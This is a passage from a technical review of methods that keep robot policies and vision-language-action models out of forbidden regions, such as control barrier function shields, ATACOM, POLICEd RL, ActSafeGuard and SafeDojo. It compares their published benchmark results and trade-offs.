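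The hardest system was a simulated one-legged hopper with 11 observed variables. The shield kept the robot upright, which earned the full reward for staying healthy, but it intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. Goodall attributes this to a weak backup controller and the small set of states within which it could provably keep the robot. An arm that can brake to a stop has a much better backup than a hopper, at least when the forbidden region does not move.

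### AEGIS, a shield for vision-language-action models

AEGIS, the method in *VLSA*, adds a CBF shield to an existing VLA without retraining it. At the start, a vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. A detector locates that object, and two depth cameras supply points on its surface. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from their average position, keeps the largest cluster, and encloses it in the smallest ellipsoid that fits. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper. The shield then changes each proposed motion only as much as needed to keep the ellipsoids apart. The correction takes 0.36 milliseconds, a small fraction of the time the VLA needs to compute an action.

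The paper tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated manipulation tasks with added obstacles, over 1,600 episodes. The base policy was π0.5. When the policy controlled both position and rotation, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9% and the task success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success improved partly because the unshielded arm often knocked over obstacles, which could then hide the target. Keeping the arm out of an empty forbidden region would not bring this benefit. On the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

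The paper does not give a safe success rate. The two averages imply that it is between 36.4% and 67.5%, because some successful episodes may have included a collision.

AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, but 31% of episodes contained a collision. The proof assumes that the system identifies the right object and that the ellipsoid completely encloses it. The paper attributes most of the remaining collisions to perception errors, including discarding too many points, and notes that parts of the arm other than the gripper sometimes collide with objects.

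Perception errors probably don't explain all of the collisions. A similar shield in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took the obstacle's exact starting position from the simulator, yet about 21% of its episodes with SafeLIBERO's static obstacles still contained a collision. It too constrained only the gripper, and it considered only one obstacle.

A shield that locates obstacles only at the start also fails when they move. Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to the benchmark, and such a shield achieved an average safe success rate of 25.5%, barely above the 21.4% without a shield. Their method, KNOWS, tracks every object and updates the shield at each step. To avoid blocking the object the robot should grasp, it uses the VLA's attention to identify which object the policy is approaching and exempts that one. KNOWS raised the safe success rate to 55.8% with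 moving obstacles. With static ones, it scored 57%, slightly below the simpler shield's 59%.

### Preparing a policy for the shield's corrections

*VLSA* describes another way a shielded policy can fail. After the shield lifts the gripper over an obstacle, the gripper may be higher above the table than it ever was in the VLA's training data. The VLA can then behave erratically and never return to the task.

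Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, address this with more varied demonstrations. They worked with a real Franka arm on two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, and always placed an obstacle on the direct path. Each policy trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more of one kind. Ordinary demonstrations took the direct path with nothing blocking it. "Varied" ones followed curved or offset paths with no obstacle present, and "avoiding" ones went over or around an obstacle. The shield followed AEGIS's design. The table shows safe success rates over 20 attempts:

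| Task and VLA | Ordinary, no shield | Ordinary, shield | Varied, shield | Avoiding, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Without a shield, every attempt hit the obstacle, although π0.5 still finished the sponge task in 30% of attempts and the drawer task in 45%. Adding a shield to the same policy prevented every collision but cut both success rates to 5%. A policy trained on varied demonstrations could continue from wherever the shield had pushed it, even though no obstacle had been in its path during training.

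The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, policies trained on the two new kinds still completed the sponge task safely in 50% and 60% of attempts, compared with 5% for policies trained on ordinary ones. The avoidance skill also carried over between tasks. A π0.5 policy trained on 100 avoiding demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task safely closed the drawer in 65% of attempts.

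None of the 240 shielded attempts in the table had a collision, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1.2%. This is far better than AEGIS's record in simulation, but each test had a single obstacle of a kind the researchers chose in advance. The demonstrations could not replace the shield. When Huang and colleagues switched it off on the sponge task, the share of π0.5's attempts without a collision fell to 80% with varied demonstrations and 65% with avoiding ones. With unfamiliar obstacles, the shares were 50% and 35%.

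Huang and colleagues trained their policies by imitation. RL fine-tuning behind a shield could provide similar experience without new demonstrations, because every rollout would include the shield's corrections. But a success reward would give little guidance at first, since the shielded π0.5 trained on ordinary demonstrations completed each task once in 20 attempts.

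## Policies that cannot output a violating action

A policy can have the constraint built in, so that the calculation that turns the network's outputs into an action always gives a permitted one. The network trains with this calculation in place and learns what its outputs do under the constraint. A shield instead changes a violating action after the policy proposes it, though a projection shield used as the policy's last layer works in much the same way as a built-in constraint.

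### ATACOM

In ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold"), the policy chooses coordinates in a space that contains only velocities compatible with the constraints, instead of choosing a velocity directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory and tests the method on a real robot arm.

For the disc, the method starts with a slack variable μ, which equals the safety margin, ‖q‖ − 0.1. It gives μ its own rule of motion, dμ/dt = α(μ)·u, where u is an imaginary extra control and α is a function that is zero at the rim and grows with μ. The slack must keep matching the real margin, so the fingertip's velocity v has to satisfy

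n·v = α(μ)·u

where n is the unit vector pointing away from the disc's centre. The combinations of v and u that satisfy this equation form a plane, the tangent space, and the policy's two outputs are coordinates on it. With the smoothly varying coordinates that Liu and colleagues recommend, an output w produces the velocity

v = w_along + w_radial · α/√(1 + α²)

Here w_along is the component of w parallel to the rim, and w_radial is the component pointing toward or away from the disc. ATACOM leaves w_along unchanged and shrinks w_radial.

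With α = e^(10μ) − 1 and μ in metres, the shrinking factor is 0.999 at the usual start, 30 cm from the rim, so the constraint barely affects the policy there. At 5 cm the factor is 0.54, which reduces a commanded approach speed of 0.25 m/s to 0.14 m/s. It falls to 0.10 at 1 cm and to zero at the rim, where only motion along the rim remains.

This avoids the action aliasing that the CBF shield caused. At 5 cm, commands to approach at 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 m/s become 0.08, 0.11 and 0.14 m/s, so they remain distinct during training. The RL algorithm also needs no changes. It records the policy's own output w, so PPO's comparison of old and new probabilities stays valid.

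A policy that always heads for the disc's centre still gets stuck, because ATACOM slows the fingertip without turning it. The policy has to learn to steer sideways. In a simulated test similar to the fingertip example, Liu and colleagues trained a point to get past a circular obstacle, with 25 runs for each choice of α. The point never hit the obstacle, even during training, and it reached the target in time with every choice except α = 0.3μ. At the scale of the fingertip example, that choice would cut the initial approach speed to 9% of the commanded speed.

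### Why small violations remain

The proof assumes continuous control, so long time steps cause violations, as they do with the CBF shield. A steeper α needs a faster controller. For example, α = e^(100μ) − 1 interferes less when the fingertip is far from the rim, but it would let a fingertip 1 cm away approach at 0.22 m/s, and one 0.05-second step at that speed would take it 0.8 mm inside.

A faster controller makes these violations smaller but cannot remove them, as the method's developers acknowledge in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021). ATACOM therefore adds a correction that pushes the robot out of the forbidden region at a speed proportional to how far it has entered. As with the CBF shield, a steady disturbance can still hold the fingertip slightly inside the region.

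Inertia keeps a robot from stopping instantly, so when the policy commands accelerations, Liu and colleagues replace the limit on position with a limit on how fast the robot may approach a forbidden region. This limit tightens as the robot gets closer, as in a control barrier function (CBF). They say that designing such limits so that the motors can always meet them is still an open problem.

### Fine-tuning on a real air-hockey table

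In Liu and colleagues' main test, a seven-joint KUKA arm hit a puck toward a goal. Of the 21 constraints, 14 were joint limits, five kept the mallet at the right height and away from the table's edges, and two kept other parts of the arm above the table. The policy chose joint velocities 50 times a second and learned with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that reuses stored experience.

In simulation, with an accurate model of the arm's top speed, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation. Liu and colleagues say this was mainly because the control frequency was low and the arm did not follow its commands exactly. Violations became more common when the model overestimated the arm's top speed, because the motors could not carry out the commands ATACOM had computed as safe.

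The trained policy scored in 87% of simulated attempts but in only 12% on the real table. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned it there for 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back. They first collected 100 episodes with the policy fixed and used them to correct its value function, much as Marvel re-estimates reward and cost before fine-tuning. The success rate was lower after 500 episodes than at the start, but it reached 71% by the end, compared with 30% for a conventional planner.

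The largest violation during evaluation was close to zero. Evaluations ran 100 episodes after every 500 training episodes, and the figure excludes violations during training. Even so, this is the most direct evidence here that RL can fine-tune a policy on a real arm under hard limits. The limits were fixed and known in advance, and the base policy came from simulation, not demonstrations.

### Directional constraints

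The factor α/√(1 + α²) slows motion away from the forbidden region as well as motion toward it. A fingertip 1 cm from the rim that tries to retreat at 0.25 m/s initially moves at only 0.026 m/s, and takes about 0.6 seconds to reach 5 cm from the rim instead of 0.16 seconds. A policy that explores close to a boundary therefore tends to stay there.

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this effect. At each step, its version applies a constraint only if the policy's command would bring the robot closer to that constraint's boundary. At the disc's rim, the fingertip can now move along the rim or away from it.

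In simulated air hockey and drone flight, with 15 runs per method, policies with directional constraints learned faster and usually performed better by the end. Violations were near zero with or without these constraints, and generally no higher with them except early in training. In the seven-joint air-hockey task, policies with directional constraints hit harder, and the faster motion may have caused small violations because ATACOM's model leaves out the low-level motor controller. The extension keeps the original guarantee only if the model is perfect, and Magliano and colleagues have not yet tried it on a real robot.

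ATACOM also needs a differentiable formula for each constraint. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learns the constraint from experience instead, but the robot then has to visit unsafe states to discover where they are, and avoiding such visits is the main reason for using ATACOM on a real arm.

### POLICEd RL

ATACOM needs a model of the robot's motion. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) does without one by making the network simple enough to check in a buffer in front of a flat boundary. It forces the network to be affine there, which means that the action is a fixed matrix times the state, plus a constant. Outside the buffer, the network can be arbitrarily complex.

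Suppose a wall occupies everything to the right of x = −0.1, and the buffer is a strip 2 cm wide in front of it. At any point in the strip, an affine policy's action is a weighted average of its actions at the strip's four corners. If the policy moves the fingertip away from the wall at 0.02 m/s or more at all four corners, it does so everywhere in the strip, so the fingertip can never get across.

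A real arm's response is only approximately linear. If its speed away from the wall can differ from a linear model by up to ε, Bouvier and colleagues require that speed to be at least 2ε at every corner. One ε covers the error in going from the real motion at the corners to the linear model, and the other covers the error in going from the model back to the real motion inside the strip. The 0.02 m/s in the example would allow for an ε of 0.01 m/s.

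The proof rests on several assumptions:

- There is one constraint, and its boundary is flat.
- The same action in the same state always has the same result.
- The action directly controls the speed toward the boundary, so inertia plays no part.
- The buffer is wider than the distance the robot can cover in one step, 1.25 cm for the fingertip.
- The estimate of ε is not too low.

The network has to learn to push outward during training, because its structure does not ensure this. The guarantee begins only when the condition holds at every corner. Training may never reach that point, and the robot may violate the constraint until it does.

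Bouvier and colleagues trained a simulated seven-joint arm to reach a target while keeping its end-effector behind a flat surface, then tested each method in 500 episodes. The methods included TD3, a standard RL algorithm, and PPO-Barrier, which learns a control barrier function alongside the policy.

| Method | Reached target | Reached target with no violation | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
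| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 93.4% | 100% |
| POLICEd RL without a penalty | 48.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| PPO-Barrier | 100% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| TD3 with a penalty | 75.8% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| TD3 without a penalty | 99.8% | 48.8% | 53.4% |
| CPO | 2.0% | 2.0% | 89.9% |

The second row confirms that the affine buffer alone is not enough, because without a penalty for violations, training did little to make the policy push outward. Bouvier and colleagues report a 40% lead in safe completion, but PPO-Barrier was only 7.2 points behind. Adding a penalty to TD3 made it less safe, which suggests that the TD3 baseline was poorly tuned.

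A disc is harder to avoid than a wall because it has no flat side. A designer could enclose it in a square, but the fingertip must then stay beyond at least one of the square's four sides, and which side that is changes as the fingertip moves around the square. Each side would need its own buffer with a different outward direction. The published algorithm makes the network affine in only one region, and Bouvier and colleagues leave multiple constraints to future work. In their closest test, a point goes around the end of a straight barrier that has a buffer on only one side.

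The number of corners in a box-shaped buffer also doubles with each state variable, so the arm's ten-variable state would give 1,024 corners. Checking every corner is infeasible for a VLA whose input is a camera image. Bouvier and colleagues have since extended the method to systems with inertia in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (2024), using the affine region to slow the robot down. This buffer would have to be at least as wide as the fingertip's stopping distance, 6.25 cm. The extension still handles only one flat constraint and deterministic motion.

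### Correcting the steps of a flow policy

In a flow-matching policy, a constraint can also be built into the steps that turn noise into an action chunk before the robot moves. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a permitted point and shortens any step that would cross a boundary so that it ends on the boundary. If every step stays within the limits, the finished chunk does too.

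For a flat boundary, the permitted fraction of a step is the remaining distance to the boundary divided by the distance the step would cover toward it. Suppose the point is 4 cm from the boundary, and the next step would move it 8 cm toward the boundary and 2 cm sideways. ActSafeGuard halves the whole step, to 4 cm toward the boundary and 1 cm sideways. A projection would also stop the point at the boundary but keep the full 2 cm of sideways movement.

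Training backpropagates through this correction. Lengthening the example step without turning it would not change where the corrected step ends, so the gradient does not favor a longer step. Turning it further sideways would move that endpoint along the boundary, so the network learns to change direction when it meets a limit.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned two large policies, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, on four simulated two-armed tasks. They set limits on joint positions, and in a second test also on joint speeds, at the extremes found in the demonstrations, so the demonstrations never broke them. Without any correction, only 51% of π0.5's steps and 23% of Fast-WAM's stayed within the position limits. With limits this tight, even the slightest overshoot is a violation, so these figures are a poor measure of danger. They do show that training on demonstrations that never break a hard limit does not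 produce a policy that respects it.

All the corrected policies kept every step within the limits. The table gives their average success rates. Truncation clips the finished chunk. Neither truncation nor projection is used during training.

| Policy and limits | No correction | Projection | Truncation | ActSafeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, position | 75.3% | 74.8% | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| π0.5, position and speed | 75.3% | 76.3% | 76.8% | 81.5% |
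| Fast-WAM, position | 83.3% | 76.3% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| Fast-WAM, position and speed | 83.3% | 75.5% | 81.8% | 83.0% |

When Ma and colleagues blocked the gradient through the shortening factor, so that the policy could not learn through the correction, success at placing a shoe with both kinds of limit in force fell from 98% to 3%. On the easier task of placing a cup with only position limits, success fell from 97% to 95%.

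Unlike a forbidden region, joint limits taken from demonstrations do not obstruct the task. In a real-robot test closer to the forbidden-region problem, an arm with a magnetic wand had to guide a ball along a track without leaving an L-shaped corridor. ActSafeGuard succeeded in all five attempts and stayed inside the corridor, while the uncorrected policy succeeded in four and crossed the corridor's edge.

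### When a collision checker is all there is

ActSafeGuard needs a formula for where a step meets the boundary. For a whole arm among obstacles, software can often check whether a given pose collides without having a formula for the set of colliding poses. *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) uses only these yes-or-no answers.

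One method checks points along each flow step until one collides, then locates the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between the last safe point and the first unsafe one. During training, it also tests pairs of points on opposite sides of the boundary point it found. It uses the pairs with one safe and one unsafe point to estimate which way the boundary faces, which gives an approximate gradient.

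They fine-tuned π0.5 on 150 demonstrations of moving a bottle around another bottle, in simulation, and ran 30 test episodes per version:

| Version | Successes | Safe steps | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13 of 30 | 78.25% | 0.071 s |
| π0.5, starting near the arm's current pose | 0 of 30 | 94.12% | 0.076 s |
| Correction without its gradient | 8 of 30 | 100% | 1.808 s |
| Full method | 11 of 30 | 100% | 1.345 s |

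The drop from 13 successes to 11 is too small to show that the correction lowers the success rate. The correction may even have increased the number of successes without violations, since all 11 were free of violations and some of the 13 may not have been. The slowdown is a clearer drawback. Each chunk took 1.345 seconds to compute, 19 times as long as without the correction, and the fingertip travels 34 cm in that time.

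The method also cannot find a way around an obstacle by itself, because it shortens a step without changing its direction. Ma and colleagues train the network along straight lines between a starting pose and each demonstrated pose. If a line runs through an obstacle, the network learns steps that the correction blocks.

### What reinforcement learning would still need

ActSafeGuard and the collision-checker method both learn by imitating demonstrations, so every training example includes the action to imitate. RL supplies only a reward, and PPO also requires the probability of each action. Ren and colleagues could calculate this for a diffusion policy because each denoising step adds Gaussian noise. Shortening the steps invalidates that calculation, because all steps that are too long in the same direction then end at the same point, which concentrates probability on the boundary.

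PPO could instead use the probability of the uncorrected step and treat the correction as part of the environment. That would keep the probabilities simple but lose the gradient through the correction, and the shoe task failed without that gradient. Exploration noise would also have to be added before the correction, because noise added afterwards could move a safe action into a forbidden region.

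Speed also matters more. ShieldVLA's arm trained for 15 million steps. If actions were computed in chunks of 20, one chunk after another, that many steps would take about 12 days with the collision-checker method and 15 hours with plain π0.5. Running simulators in parallel would shorten both times.

Both methods assume that the demonstrated actions are permitted. RL could remove this restriction, since a reward does not require it. But if every demonstration went through the forbidden region, the policy would still have to discover the detour.

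### What the guarantee covers

Each of these proofs shows that a command satisfies a formula for the constraint. If ActSafeGuard commands a position 2 mm outside the disc and the arm follows its commands to within 5 mm, the fingertip can end up 3 mm inside. Two commanded positions 1.25 cm apart on the rim are both permitted, but the straight line between them cuts 0.2 mm into the disc. Enlarging the forbidden region can allow for errors of this size, but not for a region that the camera has missed entirely.

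Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* that, for some constraints, an action's safety depends on both the command and the current state of the low-level controller. With HIL-SERL's spring-like controller, for example, the same requested position can be harmless or produce a hard push, depending on where the arm is. Bagci and colleagues therefore recalculate the permitted actions from the controller's current state at every step.

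Moving regions weaken the guarantee further. Liu and colleagues used ATACOM with a simple hand-written policy to steer a simulated robot past ten obstacles, which moved at up to 1.5 times the robot's top speed. Given the obstacles' exact velocities, the robot reached its target without a collision in 87% of episodes. It did so in 58% when ATACOM estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and in 24% when ATACOM treated the obstacles as stationary. Exact velocities could not prevent every collision, because an obstacle can outrun the robot or several can close in together.

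## What safety costs in task performance, and how the methods compare

The fingertip takes two extra steps on a route of 64 to go around the disc. In published experiments, enforcing safety has much larger effects and can either improve or reduce task performance. Adding the AEGIS shield raised one policy's success rate by a sixth and cut another's by more than a third.

### Where performance is lost

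A longer path is the only loss in performance that even a perfect policy can't avoid, and the added distance is usually small. Doubling the disc's radius to 20 cm lengthens the shortest route from 66 steps to 72. The extra distance causes failures only when the time limit is tight or the region blocks every short route.

Excess caution near the boundary can reduce task performance more. Suppose the goal is 1 cm in front of the disc. Without a shield, the fingertip covers the last 11.5 cm in about nine steps. The CBF shield with α = 2 lowers the permitted speed as the margin shrinks, so the same distance takes 24 steps. If the designer also enlarges the disc by 1.5 cm to allow for measurement error, the goal lies inside the protected zone and the robot can never reach it.

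A constraint can also make learning harder, so that training ends with a worse policy than avoiding the forbidden region requires. *SafeDojo* fine-tunes a VLA with a multiplier on predicted collisions. On one task, raising the multiplier's starting value from 0.2 to 0.6 cut task success from 74% to 36% and safe success from 58% to 26%. Avoiding the obstacles did not require this loss, because the policy trained from 0.2 did better on both measures.

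Safety checks also take time to compute. AEGIS corrects an action in less than half a millisecond, but the collision-checker method for flow policies took more than a second per chunk. Rules stated in words can be just as slow. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that translating an instruction into formal logic drastically reduces how often a robot can update its actions. The survey places this step in a separate loop that runs about once a second, while a fast geometric filter checks every action. The fingertip moves 25 cm in a second, more than the width of the disc, so it could cross the disc between runs of the slower loop.

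### Why avoiding collisions can raise success

Hitting a solid obstacle often ruins the task as well. SafeDojo found that shortcuts through obstacles could block the arm, loosen its grasp or push the target object away. On one task, removing the safety constraint lowered the success rate from 60% to 40%.

The base policy shows the same link between collisions and failure. In scenes with an obstacle near the target, it completed the task in 61% of the episodes without a collision and 36% of those with one. Part of this gap may come from difficult layouts, which make both collisions and failures more likely.

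Avoiding an empty forbidden region brings no such benefit, so tests with solid obstacles make safety look cheaper than it would be there.

### Training inside a learned video model

SafeDojo, which appeared in June 2026, lets the VLA practise in generated video instead of a simulator or the real world. For each group of four tasks, it fine-tunes a general video model on 1,500 simulated attempts, half of which include collisions. The video model takes recent camera frames, the instruction and a chunk of eight actions, and generates the eight frames that should follow. The VLA chooses its next chunk from the generated frames, and repeating these steps produces a video of a complete attempt.

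Two smaller networks score the attempt. One estimates from each generated frame whether the task is complete. The other uses the video model's internal state and the proposed actions to estimate the probability of contact at each of the next eight steps. On held-out data, the contact network's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 for ShieldVLA's image ratings. The contact network had an advantage because it was trained on the simulator's contact labels.

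The reward for an attempt is its average completion score. The cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief collision counts for more than it would in an average over every step. With perfect estimates, a fingertip that spent 4 of its 64 steps inside the disc would have a cost of 4/16 = 0.25, compared with 4/64 ≈ 0.06 if all the steps were averaged.

Training generates 16 attempts from the same starting point and normalizes reward and cost separately, as in Constrained GRPO. A multiplier λ weights the normalized cost, and the limit on average cost is 0.2.

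### Results on SafeLIBERO

AEGIS introduced the SafeLIBERO benchmark. The obstacle is near the target object at Level I and in the arm's path at Level II. SafeDojo reports its own runs of every method, all starting from the same VLA trained on collision-free demonstrations. All training used only Level I scenes. Like SafeDojo, the rival method WMPO trains in a learned video model, but it has no safety constraint.

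| Method | Task success, Level I | Safe success, Level I | Task success, Level II | Safe success, Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52.12% | 39.00% | 52.12% | 43.38% |
| AEGIS shield | 32.38% | 28.50% | 33.13% | 30.50% |
| PPO, task reward only | 54.12% | 39.88% | 52.12% | 43.25% |
| SafeVLA | 54.25% | 45.00% | 56.50% | 49.50% |
| WMPO | 60.62% | 44.88% | 55.75% | 46.12% |
| SafeDojo | 64.50% | 53.25% | 57.00% | 49.62% |

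At Level I, SafeDojo succeeded safely in 66 more episodes than SafeVLA out of 800 (50 for each of 16 tasks), a gap too large to be chance in the test episodes. At Level II, it led by one episode. The tables do not include the spread across training runs, so they do not show how much either lead would change if the policies were retrained.

SafeDojo's use of its safety constraint may explain less than half of its 8.25-point lead over SafeVLA in safe success at Level I. Without any constraint, WMPO, which trains in a video model, already scored 5 points higher than PPO, which trains in the simulator. Adding a constraint raised safe success by 5.1 points in the simulator (PPO to SafeVLA) and by 8.4 points in the video model (WMPO to SafeDojo). By this accounting, 5 points of the lead come from the training method and 3.25 from better use of the constraint.

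Even the 5 points may not come from the video model, because WMPO and SafeDojo trained a separate policy for each task, which makes learning easier. WoVR, another video-model method without a constraint, trained one policy for each group of four tasks and reached a safe success rate of only 37.62% at Level I.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

AEGIS had the lowest safe success rate but the highest share of episodes without a collision. Averaged over the Level I tasks, that share was 81.5% for AEGIS, 72.8% for SafeDojo, 71.3% for SafeVLA, 63.9% for demonstrations only and 61.4% for PPO. On a task that involves moving a mug and a pudding, AEGIS avoided every collision but never completed the task, which is the same result a robot would get by never moving.

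Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, avoid this problem by sorting episodes into four outcomes, according to whether the robot succeeded and whether it committed a violation. Applied to the SafeLIBERO results at Level I, this gives:

| Method | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Steps in contact per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 39.0% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 23.0% | 18.2 |
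| AEGIS shield | 28.5% | 3.9% | 53.0% | 14.6% | 10.8 |
| SafeVLA | 45.0% | 9.3% | 26.3% | 19.5% | 16.1 |
| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 11.3% | 19.5% | 16.0% | 10.6 |

The methods rank differently again on contact time, shown in the last column. AEGIS had far fewer episodes with a collision than SafeDojo but almost the same contact time, because its collisions lasted an average of 59 steps, compared with 39 for SafeDojo. The number of collisions may matter more when an obstacle is fragile, while contact time may matter more when its surface is hot.

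The shield and the demonstrations-only policy caused no violations during training, since neither learned by trial and error. SafeDojo's data included 750 attempts with collisions for each group of four tasks, while a SafeVLA policy for one of these groups made 4,282 unsafe attempts during training. Even 750 collisions would be too many for most real arms. To adapt its method to a real robot, SafeDojo used only simulated collisions and added 50 safe demonstrations per task.

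The ranking also changed on the real robot, where each method had ten attempts at each of five tasks. WoVR completed 66% of its attempts, but only 22% without touching the obstacle. SafeVLA completed 40% of its attempts, and 36% safely. SafeDojo was best on both measures, completing 76% of its attempts, and 70% safely.

Even safe success doesn't distinguish a robot that stays well clear of a forbidden region from one that barely avoids it. Lyu and colleagues therefore add a warning zone outside each boundary and measure the time spent in it. In one simulated episode, a robot lifted a pot successfully but spent 62% of the time in a warning zone or beyond the boundary, though a count of violations would show only one.

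Lyu and colleagues also found that stronger policies were generally safer. In their main comparison of four policies, 12.5% of the best policy's successes included a violation, compared with 37.5% of the weakest policy's. Among failures, 29% of the best policy's and 54% of the weakest policy's were unsafe, so caution does not explain most of the weakest policy's failures.

### Why the shield did worse than no shield

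In SafeDojo's test, AEGIS lowered task success by about 20 points at both levels. In *VLSA*, the paper that introduced the shield, AEGIS raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) give some independent support to the original result in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*. They ran AEGIS on the same base policy, π0.5, and measured 62.8% task success. They also reported a safe success rate of 47.2%, a measure missing from *VLSA*.

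The base policy explains part of the difference. Without a shield, π0.5 hit an obstacle in 83% of episodes, while SafeDojo's base policy, trained on collision-free demonstrations, did so in 36% at Level I. The shield had fewer collisions to prevent there, so preventing them could offset less of any harm it caused.

But the shield also caused failures in episodes that the policy would have completed safely without it. On a Level I task that involves putting two mugs on two plates, the policy succeeded safely in 60% of episodes without the shield and 4% with it. AEGIS may have picked a mug or a plate as the obstacle, which would have kept the gripper away from the place it had to reach. An oversized ellipsoid around the real obstacle could have the same effect, as could a mistake in adapting the shield to a new policy. A record of which object the shield avoided, and when it intervened, would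 help distinguish these causes.

Corrections can also push a policy off the path it has learned, as *VLSA* acknowledges. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) points out that the tasks on which AEGIS lowered π0.5's success have two stages, each of which needs a correction. Park, Hong and colleagues address this by planning a route back to the original path. When the predicted path is blocked, their software chooses a side and sets three waypoints for entering the detour, leaving it and rejoining the original path. The shield still enforces its safety condition but favors safe actions that lead toward the next waypoint. Safe success rose from 47.2% to 49.7%, or eight more episodes out of 320, an improvement small enough that it could be chance. Episodes took 8% more steps.

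The time limits also differed. On the two-stage tasks, AEGIS's failed episodes ended after 500 steps, while SafeVLA averaged 584 steps on one task, so its limit must have been at least 584. The shorter limit cannot explain the whole loss, because even if AEGIS had matched the unshielded policy on all the two-stage tasks, its average success at Level I would have been about 40%, still well below 52%.

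SafeDojo's comparison is therefore good evidence that this version of AEGIS suited this policy badly. It is weak evidence against shields in general.

### A limit met only in prediction

SafeDojo's final policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2, but the simulator recorded collisions in 27% of its Level I episodes. Both results can be correct because the limit applies to the 16 riskiest steps of imagined attempts. Even with perfect predictions, a policy whose fingertip clipped the disc for three steps in every episode would have a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, and stay within the limit. SafeDojo acknowledges that meeting the predicted limit does not establish that the deployed policy meets the original constraint.

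They also tested whether the multiplier needs to adapt. With a starting value of 0.3, keeping it fixed gave 68% task success and 46% safe success, while letting it adapt gave 60% and 48%. If each version ran the benchmark's usual 50 episodes, the difference in safe success is one episode. Adapting the multiplier reduced unsafe successes more clearly, from 22% to 12%, but that is only five episodes. Like the test of ShieldVLA's gate against a penalty, this one covers a single task.

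Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left the adaptive multiplier λ little time to change. At the final predicted cost, each update lowers λ by 0.05 × 0.099, or about 0.005. At that rate, λ would take 60 updates to fall from its starting value of 0.3 to zero, so it acts much like a fixed weight that slowly shrinks. Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA with its multiplier for 15 million steps and found a clearer advantage over fixed penalties.

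The starting value therefore needs tuning, which can bias a comparison between methods. SafeDojo compared starting values on one of the 16 test tasks and chose 0.2. On that task, safe success was 58% with 0.2 and 48% with 0.3. This difference is larger than SafeDojo's average lead over SafeVLA, so a fair comparison would tune the other methods just as carefully.

### Three kinds of shield with the same safe set

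In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection shields. All the shields used the same definition of a safe action, which makes them easier to compare. The researchers computed one set of safe states for each of two simulated systems, an inverted pendulum and a drone flying in a vertical plane, then trained policies with five RL setups and ten random seeds.

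No shielded policy committed a violation, while unshielded ones still did at the end of training. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average reward and needed fewer interventions than projection.

Projection puts the system at the edge of what is permitted, so few safe actions may remain at the next step. Small numerical errors also sometimes left its optimization without a solution. Masking worked well for policies that choose from a list of actions, but for continuous actions it could only limit the policy to a simple box of safe actions, which excluded other safe ones.

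Subtracting a constant penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervened improved both replacement and projection on the drone task. With the penalty, shielded policies received more reward than the unshielded average. This agrees with CBF-RL, in which a penalty for proposing unsafe actions made the learned policy much safer when it ran without its shield.

The ranking may not carry over to an arm that has to get past an obstacle. Both tasks in the benchmark involve holding a system steady near one point, so the shield never has to steer it around anything. A random safe action could free the fingertip stuck at the rim by pushing it sideways, whereas projection would leave it there. But random actions would also disturb a delicate grasp. All the policies learned from scratch, so the benchmark does not show how a shield affects a base policy that already works.

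### What collision-free demonstrations achieve

In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well VLAs complete tasks safely after training on safe demonstrations alone. They used a motion planner to generate 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, trained eight VLAs on them, and tested the models on tasks such as reaching around clutter or around a hand holding an object. Any violation ended the episode as a failure, so their success rate counts only safe successes.

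π0.5 had the best overall results. In the hardest version of the hand task, with unfamiliar objects and hand poses, it succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and collided in 10.0%. The remaining 38.7% failed without a collision. Across the benchmark, Cui and colleagues saw robots stop too cautiously, swing back and forth until time ran out, get stuck in awkward poses or grasp the wrong object.

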